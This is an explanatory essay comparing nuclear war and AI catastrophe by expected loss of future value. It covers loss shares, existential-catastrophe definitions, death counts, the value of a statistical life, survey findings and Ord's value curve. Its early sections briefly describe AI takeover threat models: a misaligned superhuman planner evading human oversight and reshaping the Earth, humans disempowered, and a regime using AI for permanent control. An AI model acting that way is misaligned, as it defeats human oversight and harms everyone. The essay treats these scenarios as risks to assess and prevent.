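# Comparing Nuclear War and AI Catastrophe on a Common Scale of Lost Value

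## What is being compared, and why probabilities alone are not enough

Researchers study both nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence as dangers that could end human civilisation. In 2023 many leading technologists signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories did not say how to compare these dangers. Governments and funders have to compare them, because money spent on one is not available for the other and because some measures affect both. A treaty that keeps AI systems out of nuclear command, for example, might change the probability of each.

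The nuclear case is a war between states with large arsenals. Much of the harm would probably come after the explosions. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities, industrial sites and oilfields rises into the upper atmosphere, blocks sunlight for years and makes crops fail over much of the world. Climate modellers disagree about how much soot would get that high. One group estimates that a war between the United States and Russia would kill more than five billion people, while another expects a less severe outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that such a war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, but would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, also thought nuclear war was unlikely to lead to extinction, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*.

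"AI catastrophe" covers a wider range of outcomes. Everyone might die. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a system with superhuman planning ability, imperfectly aligned with human goals, that evades human oversight and remakes the Earth's environment without regard for human survival. Humans might instead survive but have no say in what happens, which *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, likens to the way people conserve giant pandas. Or a few people might keep control of AI and use it against everyone else. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, includes the case of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Experts dispute how likely any of these outcomes is. The RAND researchers thought extinction through AI was possible but extremely difficult to bring about,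 and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that many leading AI researchers consider it highly unlikely.

### Probability times loss share

Nuclear war and an AI catastrophe would not do equal damage, so the likelier one is not necessarily the bigger problem. Comparing them requires weighting each probability by the damage that catastrophe would do.

Expected value supplies one. List the outcomes that could follow, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add the products. A venture with a 90% chance of yielding 100 and a 10% chance of yielding nothing has an expected value of 90. *Expected future value* is the same sum taken over humanity's possible long-run futures. How much a catastrophe takes from it depends on the probability that the catastrophe happens (P) and on its *loss share* (L), the expected fraction of future value that it removes if it does happen:

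expected loss = P × L

Extinction usually counts as a 100% loss on this scale. Greaves defines the value of humanity's future as what would be lost if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly, and measures other losses as fractions of that. This lets us compare two losses without first estimating what the future is worth in lives or dollars.

In an invented example, a nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening and would remove 5% of future value, while an AI catastrophe has a 0.1% chance and would remove all of it. The war is ten times as likely, but its expected loss is 0.05% of future value (1% × 5%), half the 0.1% expected from the AI catastrophe (0.1% × 100%). If survivors of the war would find it harder to rebuild, so that L_n, the loss share of nuclear war, is 20%, the war's expected loss becomes 0.2%. The war is then worse in expectation, although neither probability has changed.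 The two expected losses are equal when L_n is 10%, because the war is ten times as likely and would remove a tenth as much value.

The same multiplication gives the value of prevention. Changes in probability are measured here in percentage points (pp), so a fall from 3% to 2% is 1 pp, although it removes a third of the risk. With the first set of figures, reducing the chance of war by 0.1 pp preserves 0.005% of future value, while the same reduction for the AI catastrophe preserves 0.1%, twenty times as much.

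A loss share is an average, so the same number can describe very different prospects. An L of 5% might mean a one-in-twenty chance that survivors never rebuild, with no lasting harm otherwise, or it might mean that the future will certainly be 5% worse than it would have been.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic reason for considering extinction far worse than other disasters, in a passage quoted in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people, he believed, see a larger gap between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was larger, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. His ranking depends on the assumption that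 the surviving 1% would eventually carry on civilisation. If they never did, the gap between the two wars would be much smaller.

### Eight terms that are easy to confuse

*Extinction* means the death of all humans. A *global catastrophe* kills a large share of humanity, whether or not the rest recover. The lower limit is a convention. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today.

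An *existential catastrophe* is extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth. An existential risk is the chance of such an event. Bostrom defines it as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or will permanently lose most of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Greaves sets this beside Toby Ord's definition of the catastrophe itself, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and a dystopia that leaves civilisation intact but fixed in a form with little or no value.

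An existential catastrophe can happen without extinction, as in the panda scenario, where people are still alive. Extinction might also happen without an existential catastrophe. If humans died out and other beings of equal intelligence and capacity for well-being took their place, Greaves would not automatically call that a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. An existential catastrophe differs from a global one in being permanent. A war that killed five billion people would be only a global catastrophe if the survivors' descendants recovered fully. A bloodless takeover that nobody could ever undo might be existential without being global in this sense.

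*Collapse* is the worldwide loss of industrial civilisation, with survivors. The term describes how the survivors live, while "global catastrophe" describes how many people died, so a war that killed hundreds of millions but left industry running in the countries it spared would be a global catastrophe without being a collapse. *Recovery* is the return of the survivors' descendants to an industrial, technologically advancing civilisation. People who farmed at subsistence level for the next hundred thousand years would have survived without recovering. A new industrial world would count as a recovery even if its politics and values were quite different from those before the collapse. Bostrom thinks that one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, perhaps following a global thermonuclear war, and that anyone who proposes a permanent collapse needs to explain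 why they would not.

A *trajectory change*, as used here, is a very long-lasting change, other than extinction, in how good the future is. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the value of humanity over time as a curve. The area under the curve is the value of the future, and the area between two curves is what an action gains or loses. A collapse followed by full recovery is a dip in the curve, while a trajectory change leaves the curve lower or higher from then on. William MacAskill, in a comment on *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, describes the value of the future as its average value over time multiplied by its duration. Survival adds duration, and a good trajectory change raises the average. A large enough change for the worse is also an existential catastrophe, but a permanent loss of 5% is too small to count as one.

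*Lock-in* is the fixing of values, institutions or a distribution of power so firmly that they last indefinitely. It is one way a trajectory change can become lasting, and it can preserve good arrangements as well as bad ones. Events that are not themselves lock-ins may still shape a later one. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses that time to find the means to hold on for twenty more, and within those twenty acquires AI able to entrench the regime permanently. A nuclear war could matter in a similar way, by changing who holds power when lock-in becomes possible.

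### Lost potential or lost expected value

Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential. Greaves asks what potential is, and whether the term would be better defined as a loss of expected value. The choice of definition affects whether a nuclear war that humanity survives counts as an existential catastrophe.

Suppose potential means the value of the best future still possible. Greaves applies this reading to a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. Because the best future is still possible, humanity's potential is intact and the dictatorship is not an existential catastrophe. That seems plainly wrong. If a free future is worth 100 and the dictatorship nothing, the takeover has cut expected value from 100 to 1. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt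 and Ord, 2015) had already used a similar case to argue that "potential isn't binary", and defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, the takeover is a catastrophe even if people later escape, and the escape is a separate event that brings a large gain.

Suppose the dictatorship is replaced by a nuclear war whose survivors have a 40% chance of ever recovering. A recovered world would be as good as one without the war, and an unrecovered world would be worth almost nothing by comparison. The best future is still possible, so by the test of potential the war is not an existential catastrophe. Expected value, however, has fallen by about 60%. Whether that is "a large fraction" depends on the threshold. Greaves regards both 50% and 90% as reasonable choices, and the war counts only at 50%. If the chance of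 recovery were 5%, the war would count at either threshold. If it were 95%, the war would count at neither, but its loss share would still be about 5%.

Greaves also rejects defining potential as what humanity may expect if it acts as well as it can, because dictatorships are frightening to the extent that nobody expects humanity to act well under them. Nuclear war raises the same problem, since what perfectly wise survivors would achieve is a poor guide to what actual survivors would. She concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value, though she grants that her argument is not watertight. She defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value.

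She allows that one could judge by results instead, and call a war existential only if most of the value was actually lost. That is coherent, but people deciding what to prevent need to know in advance which wars qualify, and under this definition nobody could.

Greaves also separates what an event causes from what it reveals. She imagines a dictatorship that is secretly permanent. When the public finds out, its expectations for the future fall sharply, but the harm came from the takeover. She therefore measures the loss by asking how things would go if the event occurred, and leaves out whatever its occurrence would merely teach us. This matters for L_n because news of a nuclear war would also be evidence that the great powers handle crises worse than people had thought, and so may handle AI badly. Part of the resulting drop in expectations would reflect existing faults. Preventing the war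 would not fix those faults, so that part does not belong in the war's loss share.

Since the threshold is arbitrary, counting existential catastrophes is a poor measure of what is at stake. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to nothing, but make the future 5% worse at every later time. Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, we should choose the government. If the undamaged future is worth 100, expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. No one would define the 5% loss as an existential catastrophe, but it outweighs the extinction risk because it is certain. A survivable nuclear war may cause a loss of this middling size, which would be counted in a loss share but missed by a yes-or-no category.

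Not everyone accepts extinction as the benchmark. Greaves notes that some views in population ethics give less weight to lives that never begin, that others care far more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness, and that some people think the harm humans do to other species outweighs the good of human survival. She points out that even people who hold such views are likely to regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a very great evil. For them the takeover could be worse than extinction, and its loss share would then exceed 100%.

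Comparing the two dangers requires answering three questions. Should the unit be deaths or lost future value? In that unit, how large are L_n and L_a, the loss shares of a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe? And when a single action changes the probability of both, how should we add its benefits?

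## Counting deaths and years of life lost

The most familiar way to measure a catastrophe is to count the people it would kill. Its expected deaths are that number multiplied by the probability of the catastrophe. A 1% chance of a war that kills 5 billion people comes to 50 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive comes to 8 million. By this measure, the war is about six times as bad as the AI catastrophe. In the last section's invented example, which used the same probabilities, the AI catastrophe was twice as bad as the war because the war removed only 5% of future value.

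Counting life-years weights each death by the number of years the person would otherwise have lived, so a child's death counts for more than that of someone aged eighty. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, extinction would mean 320 billion life-years lost, and a war that kills 5 billion people of all ages would mean 200 billion. Extinction is 1.6 times as bad as the war whether we count deaths or life-years. The ratio differs between the two units only when a catastrophe kills an unusual mix of ages. If the war killed mostly older people through famine, and the dead had 30 years left on average, 150 billion life-years would be lost and extinction would be about 2.1 times as bad. Neither unit includes people not yet born.

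### How many people a nuclear war would kill

Estimates of the death toll from nuclear war include the people the explosions would kill and those who would starve afterwards. To estimate the first group, Cold War analysts built models that predicted deaths and injuries from a given set of strikes. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that these models often showed hundreds of millions of prompt deaths in an all-out war between the superpowers. Even a fairly limited war could kill tens of millions. Many more would have injuries that hospitals could normally treat, and some of them would die for lack of care.

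The famine that follows a nuclear winter would probably be worse. Luisa Rodriguez estimated in 2019 that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a famine with 5.5 billion expected deaths. Xia and colleagues, who studied how soot from a nuclear war would reduce crops, fisheries and livestock, published a similar figure in 2022. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley rely on both estimates when they assume that a full-scale war would kill at least 5 billion people. Shulman's own estimate is lower, though he still expects billions of deaths. He thinks that the two countries would use fewer warheads on average, that a nuclear winter this severe is less likely, and that emergency measures would have a better chance of preventing mass starvation.

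Much of the disagreement is about soot. Firestorms in cities would carry black smoke into the upper troposphere, the layer where weather happens, or straight into the stratosphere above it. Sunlight heats dark particles, so smoke that stopped in the upper troposphere could then rise further. Rain does not wash particles out of the stratosphere, so a modest amount of soot there can cool the surface for years. The severity of the cooling depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere and how strongly it absorbs light, and scientists disagree about both.

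Willis and colleagues show how widely estimates of the soot reaching the stratosphere can vary. They consider an attack with fifty 15-kiloton weapons on every city of at least 10 million people (there were 31 in 2016). Work by Toon, Robock and colleagues implies that each city would produce up to 5.2 million tonnes of soot. If between 80% and 100% of it reached the stratosphere, the total there would be just under 165 million tonnes. Reisner and colleagues, who modelled a regional nuclear war, put the share at 6%, which would bring the total below 10 million tonnes. A smaller total could still be harmful, because several analyses have found that even a war between India and Pakistan could cool the world enough to disrupt farming seriously over large areas.

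The comparison with extinction depends heavily on which estimate of the war's death toll is right. If a war killed 5 billion people, extinction would be 1.6 times as bad. If emergency measures or a milder winter kept the toll to 2 billion, extinction would be four times as bad. If there were no famine and the war killed 500 million people directly, it would be sixteen times as bad. The figure of 1.6 is near the bottom of a wide range and applies only if the more pessimistic climate modellers are right.

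Nobody in this dispute expects a nuclear war to kill everyone. The worst case, 165 million tonnes of soot, is far below the 750 million to 2.5 billion tonnes that the asteroid impact 66 million years ago put into the stratosphere. Willis and colleagues conclude that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction unless governments design and use weapons for that purpose.

There is no comparable death toll for AI. Willis and colleagues don't estimate one, since they think AI does harm mainly by making other dangers worse, including nuclear war. Comparisons therefore usually assume that an AI catastrophe kills everyone, which sets an upper limit of 8 billion deaths. Measured by deaths, an AI catastrophe can be at most 1.6 times as bad as a nuclear war that kills 5 billion. Someone who accepted this measure and the pessimistic toll of 5 billion would give priority to nuclear war whenever it was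 more than 1.6 times as likely as an AI catastrophe.

### What preventing those deaths is worth

Governments put a monetary value on preventing deaths when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the *value of a statistical life*, which economists derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. Suppose each of a thousand people would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and that total is the value of a statistical life. Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, stresses in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction*, a lecture he gave in May 2026, that this figure does not put a price on any particular person's life. US agencies use about $10 million or more. At $10 million, a rule costing $500 million is worth its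 cost if it prevents at least 50 expected deaths.

Shulman and Thornley apply this ordinary test to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if spread evenly over the century. In a catastrophe that kills 5 billion of 9 billion people, the average person has a five-in-nine chance of dying. After allowing for people who will die of other causes first, Shulman and Thornley estimate that a given US citizen has roughly a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

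At $10 million per life, a programme that cut this risk by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, would be worth $10,000 to each American. That comes to $3.4 trillion for a population of about 340 million, not counting deaths abroad or future generations. Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes "even if future generations do not matter at all".

Shulman and Thornley treat all of Ord's 10% risk from AI as the risk of catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. This is doubtful because Ord's figure is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which by his definition includes a permanent dystopia in which most people survive. Without AI, the same calculation gives a personal risk of about 0.45% per decade, less than half their figure. The case for spending more would still hold after that correction, but much of the danger from AI may come from outcomes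 that kill few people, and the value of a statistical life cannot be used to price those.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works out a spending level. The economist Charles Jones imagines a typical person who faces a single chance of extinction at the end of the next decade and who can give up some consumption now to make it smaller. This person cares only about their own remaining life. They should keep spending until another dollar would bring as much benefit through consumption as through a better chance of survival, which gives the condition

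s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the probability of extinction. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value for η and 1% for δ. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income on reducing the risk.

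That is a rough lower figure, because effectiveness and risk both change as spending rises. In the full model, Jones's baseline assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. When Jones varies the assumptions at random across many runs, the best level averages above 8%, and spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most runs. Spending nothing is best only when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

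These results are sensitive to η, which nobody has measured. No one knows how much alignment research or monitoring a given sum would buy, or whether that work would succeed. Jones compares his figures with Covid-19, when the United States gave up almost 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, but he does not claim this was the right amount.

Jones notes that the same framework could apply to other dangers. For someone who cares only about their own survival, a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills five people in eight is a 0.625% chance of dying. Removing that risk is worth $62,500 to them, and removing a 1% chance of extinction is worth $100,000, so the ratio is again 1.6.

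### The case for counting deaths

The main advantage of counting deaths is that almost everyone agrees they matter. Measuring lost future value requires a view about how many people will live, how good their lives will be and whether it matters that they exist. Shulman and Thornley point out that many people reject the idea that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed.

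Shulman and Thornley also argue that counting future lives equally with present ones would justify too much. If 80 trillion people could live in the future, a number that Willis and colleagues mention, then reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 80 million expected lives, and a government could accept tens of millions of deaths now in exchange. Shulman and Thornley think that no democracy could govern this way, whereas a cost-benefit test that counts only present people would lead to much more prevention without requiring ruinous sacrifices from them.

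Counting deaths also allows comparison with ordinary causes of mortality. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, then Ord's 5% per century amounts to about 2.5 million expected deaths a year. The mathematician Martin Hellman puts the chance at about 1% per year, which amounts to 50 million. The expected annual toll of nuclear war is therefore about a quarter of cancer's or five times as large, depending on which probability one accepts.

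Some philosophers think deaths are close to the right unit in principle because they hold a *person-affecting view*. As Leigh describes it, an outcome is better only if it is better for a living person, so making people happy is good but creating happy people is not. On a strict version, extinction is terrible for the 8 billion people who die but bad for nobody else, because people who are never born lose nothing.

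In a RAND assessment of six dangers that Congress had requested, Willis and colleagues decided that deaths alone were "an insufficient metric", since a disaster could kill relatively few people and still bring civil society to a halt. They therefore considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and *reduced human capability*, which covers losses such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. They recorded deaths only by order of magnitude, with a top band of "billions or more", so a war that kills 5 billion people and an AI that kills 8 billion would fall in the same band.

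According to the RAND study, nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and destroy hundreds of trillions of dollars in economic value. For AI, the study lists destabilised governments and infrastructure and disempowered people, and it rates the evidence as poor. It does not multiply harm by probability to rank the two, because the researchers thought such a ranking would hide more than it revealed. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to above 80%, and the researchers judged the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain. The study's four headings cover harms that a death count omits, but it gives no rate for exchanging one kind of harm for another. An official dividing a budget between the two dangers therefore could not tell from the study which is worse.

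### Two hard cases

If a small group used AI to take permanent control of the world without killing anyone, the takeover would cause zero expected deaths, however likely it was. A government that counted only deaths would therefore spend nothing to prevent it. If the new rulers also used AI to cure diseases, the takeover would count as an improvement.

It would help to weight life-years by quality, as health economists do when they count a year of serious illness as less than a year of good health. Suppose people would regard a year under the dictatorship as worth 70% of a free one. If 8 billion people each have 40 years left to live, the loss is 96 billion life-years, equal to the deaths of 2.4 billion people. A person-affecting view can include this harm because the victims are alive.

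The sum still stops when the last person now living dies. A dictatorship that fell after a century would therefore score the same as one that lasted a hundred thousand years, although permanence is much of what makes such a regime frightening. A strict person-affecting view cannot easily add the later victims. A world dictatorship would change who has children with whom and when, so different people would be born. If their lives are worth living, the takeover was not worse for them, because without it they would not have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Some people take it as a reason to reject the strict view, since it seems odd that nobody born into a tyranny has been harmed by its creation.

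The second case is Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. In a population of 8 billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills 80 million more. Counted in deaths, the second war is about 1% worse, and preventing the additional deaths would be worth about as much as preventing any other disaster that killed 80 million people.

Someone with a person-affecting view can accept this result. The extra 80 million deaths are a dreadful harm, and on that view they are the whole difference. The drawback of accepting it is clearer in a choice between two programmes, one that would remove a 2% chance of a war that kills 5 billion people and another that would remove a 1% chance of extinction. The first saves 100 million expected lives and the second 80 million, so the death count favours the first, even if the survivors of the war were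 certain to rebuild and their descendants were to live well for millions of years. The second programme raises the chance that such descendants will exist by only 1 percentage point, so the first is the better choice if their existence is worth less than 2 billion lives today.

The dictatorship case is the stronger objection to counting deaths, because a person can accept it without believing that it matters whether future people exist. They need only think that living people can suffer great harm without dying.

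### Extinction as the end of a series

Leigh argues that economists who treat extinction as a very large shock miss that it is a separate economic category. In most disasters that economists study, output falls and then grows again. He writes social welfare as the sum over time of the benefit people get from consumption, discounted more the further in the future it comes and multiplied by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. An ordinary catastrophe lowers consumption for a while, whereas extinction permanently reduces the survival term, and so every later entry in the sum, to zero.

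This explains why a death count puts extinction so close to a survivable war. The count includes only the loss to people alive at the time, and the two events differ mainly in what comes later. But Leigh's formula also has a weakness when applied to nuclear war, because it has no separate term for the number of people alive. A war that killed half of humanity would appear in it only as a fall in consumption, followed by a recovery. Leigh acknowledges elsewhere in the lecture that economists who study disasters need to value lost lives as well as lost output.

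The result also depends on the discount rate. Economists often discount future income by 3% to 5% a year. At 5%, a benefit a century away counts for less than 1% of the same benefit today, so almost all of the later entries become negligible anyway and extinction again counts as a large shock. Leigh objects that the same rate makes one life today worth more than 8 billion lives five hundred years from now, which he thinks few people would accept.

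Critics reply that speculation about the far future should not steer public policy. The political scientist Joseph Nye, whom Willis and colleagues quote, warned of a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Others fear that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from harms AI already causes, such as invasions of privacy. Another difficulty is that nobody can say how many people will be alive in ten thousand years, let alone how happy they will be.

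This reply is partly right, because a government that set its budget by multiplying tiny probabilities by trillions of possible future lives could justify almost any expense. But it does not need this method, since the deaths of living people alone justify far more than governments now spend. Uncertainty about probabilities is a weaker objection, because the chance of a nuclear war is equally hard to estimate whether the unit is deaths or future value.

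The reply is much less convincing about how to divide the money. Leaving out later generations gives them a weight of zero, which is as much a judgement about their value as any other weight. If a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people and is twice as likely as an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, the war ranks first by expected deaths among people alive today. Giving even a modest value to later generations could reverse the order. Leigh observes that people care about later generations, since they talk of being good ancestors and hope that their great-great-grandchildren will live well.

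Shulman and Thornley's proposal respects this concern without imposing it on anyone. They argue that governments should fund goods that mainly benefit the distant future, but only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them. Their main example is refuges that would help civilisation recover after a catastrophe. Such refuges would save few of the people alive today, so a cost-benefit test based only on deaths would give them little value, even if they determined whether the survivors ever rebuilt.

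## Counting the share of the future that is lost

A refuge that helps survivors rebuild is valuable mainly for what it makes possible in later centuries, so any unit used to measure its value has to include those centuries. Because of them, Parfit (1984) thought the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war. He wrote that if all of civilised history, past and possible, were a single day, the part so far would last a fraction of a second.

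Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of happiness that future people would have enjoyed. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness, but cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and expects the highest achievements to come in later centuries. People who disagree about what makes the future valuable can therefore agree that extinction would destroy nearly all of that value.

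### Whether most people agree

Parfit also believed that most people would reject his ranking. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this on 1,251 British participants in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", since peace has pleasant associations, and did not specify the kind of catastrophe. Their smaller catastrophe killed 80% of people rather than 99%, which made recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the gap was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying. Only 23% of them chose the second gap, as Parfit did.

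Four other groups each read an altered version. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third group also read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could still have a long future if some people survived. The fourth group read about a future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach unless it went extinct. The table gives the percentage in each group who sided with Parfit, counting only people who ranked the outcomes as expected.

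| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and seldom think about the long run unless prompted. The evidence is fairly good, although the American result for sterility could be due to chance. They also attribute the jump in the last row to the quality of the future. That explanation is less certain, because in that version the survivors definitely recover, whereas the reminder said only that they might. A participant who doubted that the remaining 20% would ever rebuild could care a great deal about the future and still think the smaller catastrophe almost as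 bad as extinction.

Most people do not put preventing extinction first, even if they think it would be very bad. About two-thirds of the Americans surveyed by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. But when 251 Americans ranked eight social problems, they put reducing the risk of extinction sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another experiment, the researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved to be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. It fell to 9.5% among people who had first considered a threat to a city of one million, but those people gave extinction no higher priority than the others did. Their priorities apparently did not come from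 multiplying probabilities by stakes. A government that compares dangers by lost future value would therefore be using a method that many of its citizens do not use.

### The future as an area under a curve

Accepting Parfit's ranking requires only believing that the future is very large. Comparing extinction with a war that humanity survives also requires a way to measure partial losses, and Ord's curve of humanity's value over time provides one. The area under the curve, V, is its average height multiplied by its length, τ, the number of years humanity has left.

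This works only if total value is the sum of the value at each time. Many theories of population ethics meet that condition, including the view that more happy lives are always better. A theory that ranks futures by the average well-being of everyone who will ever live fails it, because each life's contribution then depends on lives at other times. Ord also gives a benefit the same weight no matter when it occurs.

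He names four idealised ways to change the curve permanently. Each has an opposite, and the opposites are what matter for catastrophes.

| Change | Effect on the curve | Value added | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Every stage arrives the same number of years earlier | (final height − present height) × years advanced | Delay |
| Speed-up | Everything happens faster by a constant factor | (final height − average height) × fraction of time saved × τ | Slow-down |
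| Gain | The height rises by a fixed amount | amount × τ | Loss |
| Enhancement | The height rises by a fixed percentage | percentage × V | Diminution |

With a 1% speed-up, humanity would achieve in 100 years what would otherwise have taken 101. The formulas for advancements and speed-ups apply when humanity will end at a fixed date, whatever it does. An enhancement of 1% makes every future moment 1% more valuable, so the gain is larger when the future is longer or more valuable on average.

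Preventing extinction also multiplies the whole area. Raising humanity's chance of surviving the near future from 80% to 81% increases the expected value of the future by 1.25% (81 ÷ 80), which is as good as making every future moment 1.25% better. Similarly, a war that left all later centuries 5% worse would remove 5% of V. Ord warns that many apparent enhancements are temporary, because someone would have made the same improvement later. Damage can be temporary too. If a war destroyed democratic institutions that people would restore two centuries later, it would cause a temporary dip and no diminution.

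A collapse followed by full recovery is a delay. Suppose survivors' descendants take a thousand years to return to today's level, and history then continues as it would have without the war. How much value is lost depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the end comes from outside on a fixed date, as when the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, the delay removes the last thousand years of that history. The loss is the value of those years minus whatever value people had during the collapse. If value per year is fairly constant and the years of collapse are worth almost nothing, the loss is about 0.1% of a future lasting a million years, or one part in a million of a future lasting a billion.

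If the end instead comes from something humanity does, such as inventing a dangerous technology, the delay postpones the end too, and no later value is lost. If the people who lived through the collapse had lives worth living, their years even add to the total. This odd conclusion about a war that killed billions of people follows from adding up value by date, which allows later lives to make up for those the war cut short. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has a reason to count the deaths separately, alongside the loss of future value.

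Some delays would remove a much larger share of the future. If humanity had only 10,000 years left, a thousand-year collapse would remove about a tenth of its future. A delay also matters more when the best years come last. If value grew by 0.1% a year until a fixed end, a thousand-year delay would make every later moment 63% less valuable. Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially for so long, and thinks it more plausible that value would grow with the cube of time if people spread through space. Value at the end would then be four times the average, and a thousand-year delay would remove about 0.4% of the value of a million-year future.

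A delay also exposes people to more danger. Ord points out that an advancement could be worthwhile because it avoids the risks of the years it skips. By the same reasoning, a collapse adds a thousand years in which an asteroid could strike.

### The loss share of a nuclear war

The loss share L_n needs three numbers. Let e be the chance that a nuclear war causes extinction, r the chance that civilisation recovers if some people survive, and d the fraction of value missing from the recovered world compared with a world that had no war. A war can then end in one of three ways:

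- Everyone dies, with probability e. The whole future is lost.
- Some people survive but civilisation never recovers, with probability (1 − e)(1 − r). This also counts as a total loss.
- Civilisation recovers, with probability (1 − e)r. A fraction d of the future is lost.

Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives

L_n = e + (1 − e)[(1 − r) + r × d]

Researchers dispute all three numbers, so the values here are only illustrative. With e = 0.1%, r = 95% and d = 5%, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. Multiplying by 0.999 and adding 0.001 gives 0.0984, so the war would remove about 9.8% of future value.

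Extinction contributes only 0.1 percentage points of this loss, the chance that survivors never recover contributes 5.0, and the worse world after recovery contributes 4.7. Doubling e to 0.2% would raise L_n only to 9.9%, while either lowering r from 95% to 90% or raising d from 5% to 10% would raise it to 14.6%. Even people who agree that nuclear war would almost certainly not cause extinction can therefore reach very different loss shares. When all three dangers are small, their sum is a good approximation of the loss share, here 0.1% + 5% + 5% = 10.1%.

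With L_n, the share of the future lost in a nuclear war, at 9.8%, reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 pp is worth as much as reducing the chance of nuclear war by about 10 pp. Measured by deaths, the same reduction in AI risk was worth only a 1.6 pp reduction in the chance of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people.

The formula counts an unrecovered world as worthless, though it would probably have some value, since people would still live in it. Ord makes a similar simplification for existential catastrophes in general, and calculates that preventing them would be 10% less valuable if a tenth of the value remained. If an unrecovered world kept a tenth of the future's value, L_n would fall from 9.8% to 9.3%. The formula also ignores the value lost to delay. In a million-year future, a thousand-year collapse would add about 0.1 percentage points to the loss,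 roughly as much as extinction does. Finally, d is an average, and it could exceed 100% if some recovered worlds were worse than no world at all.

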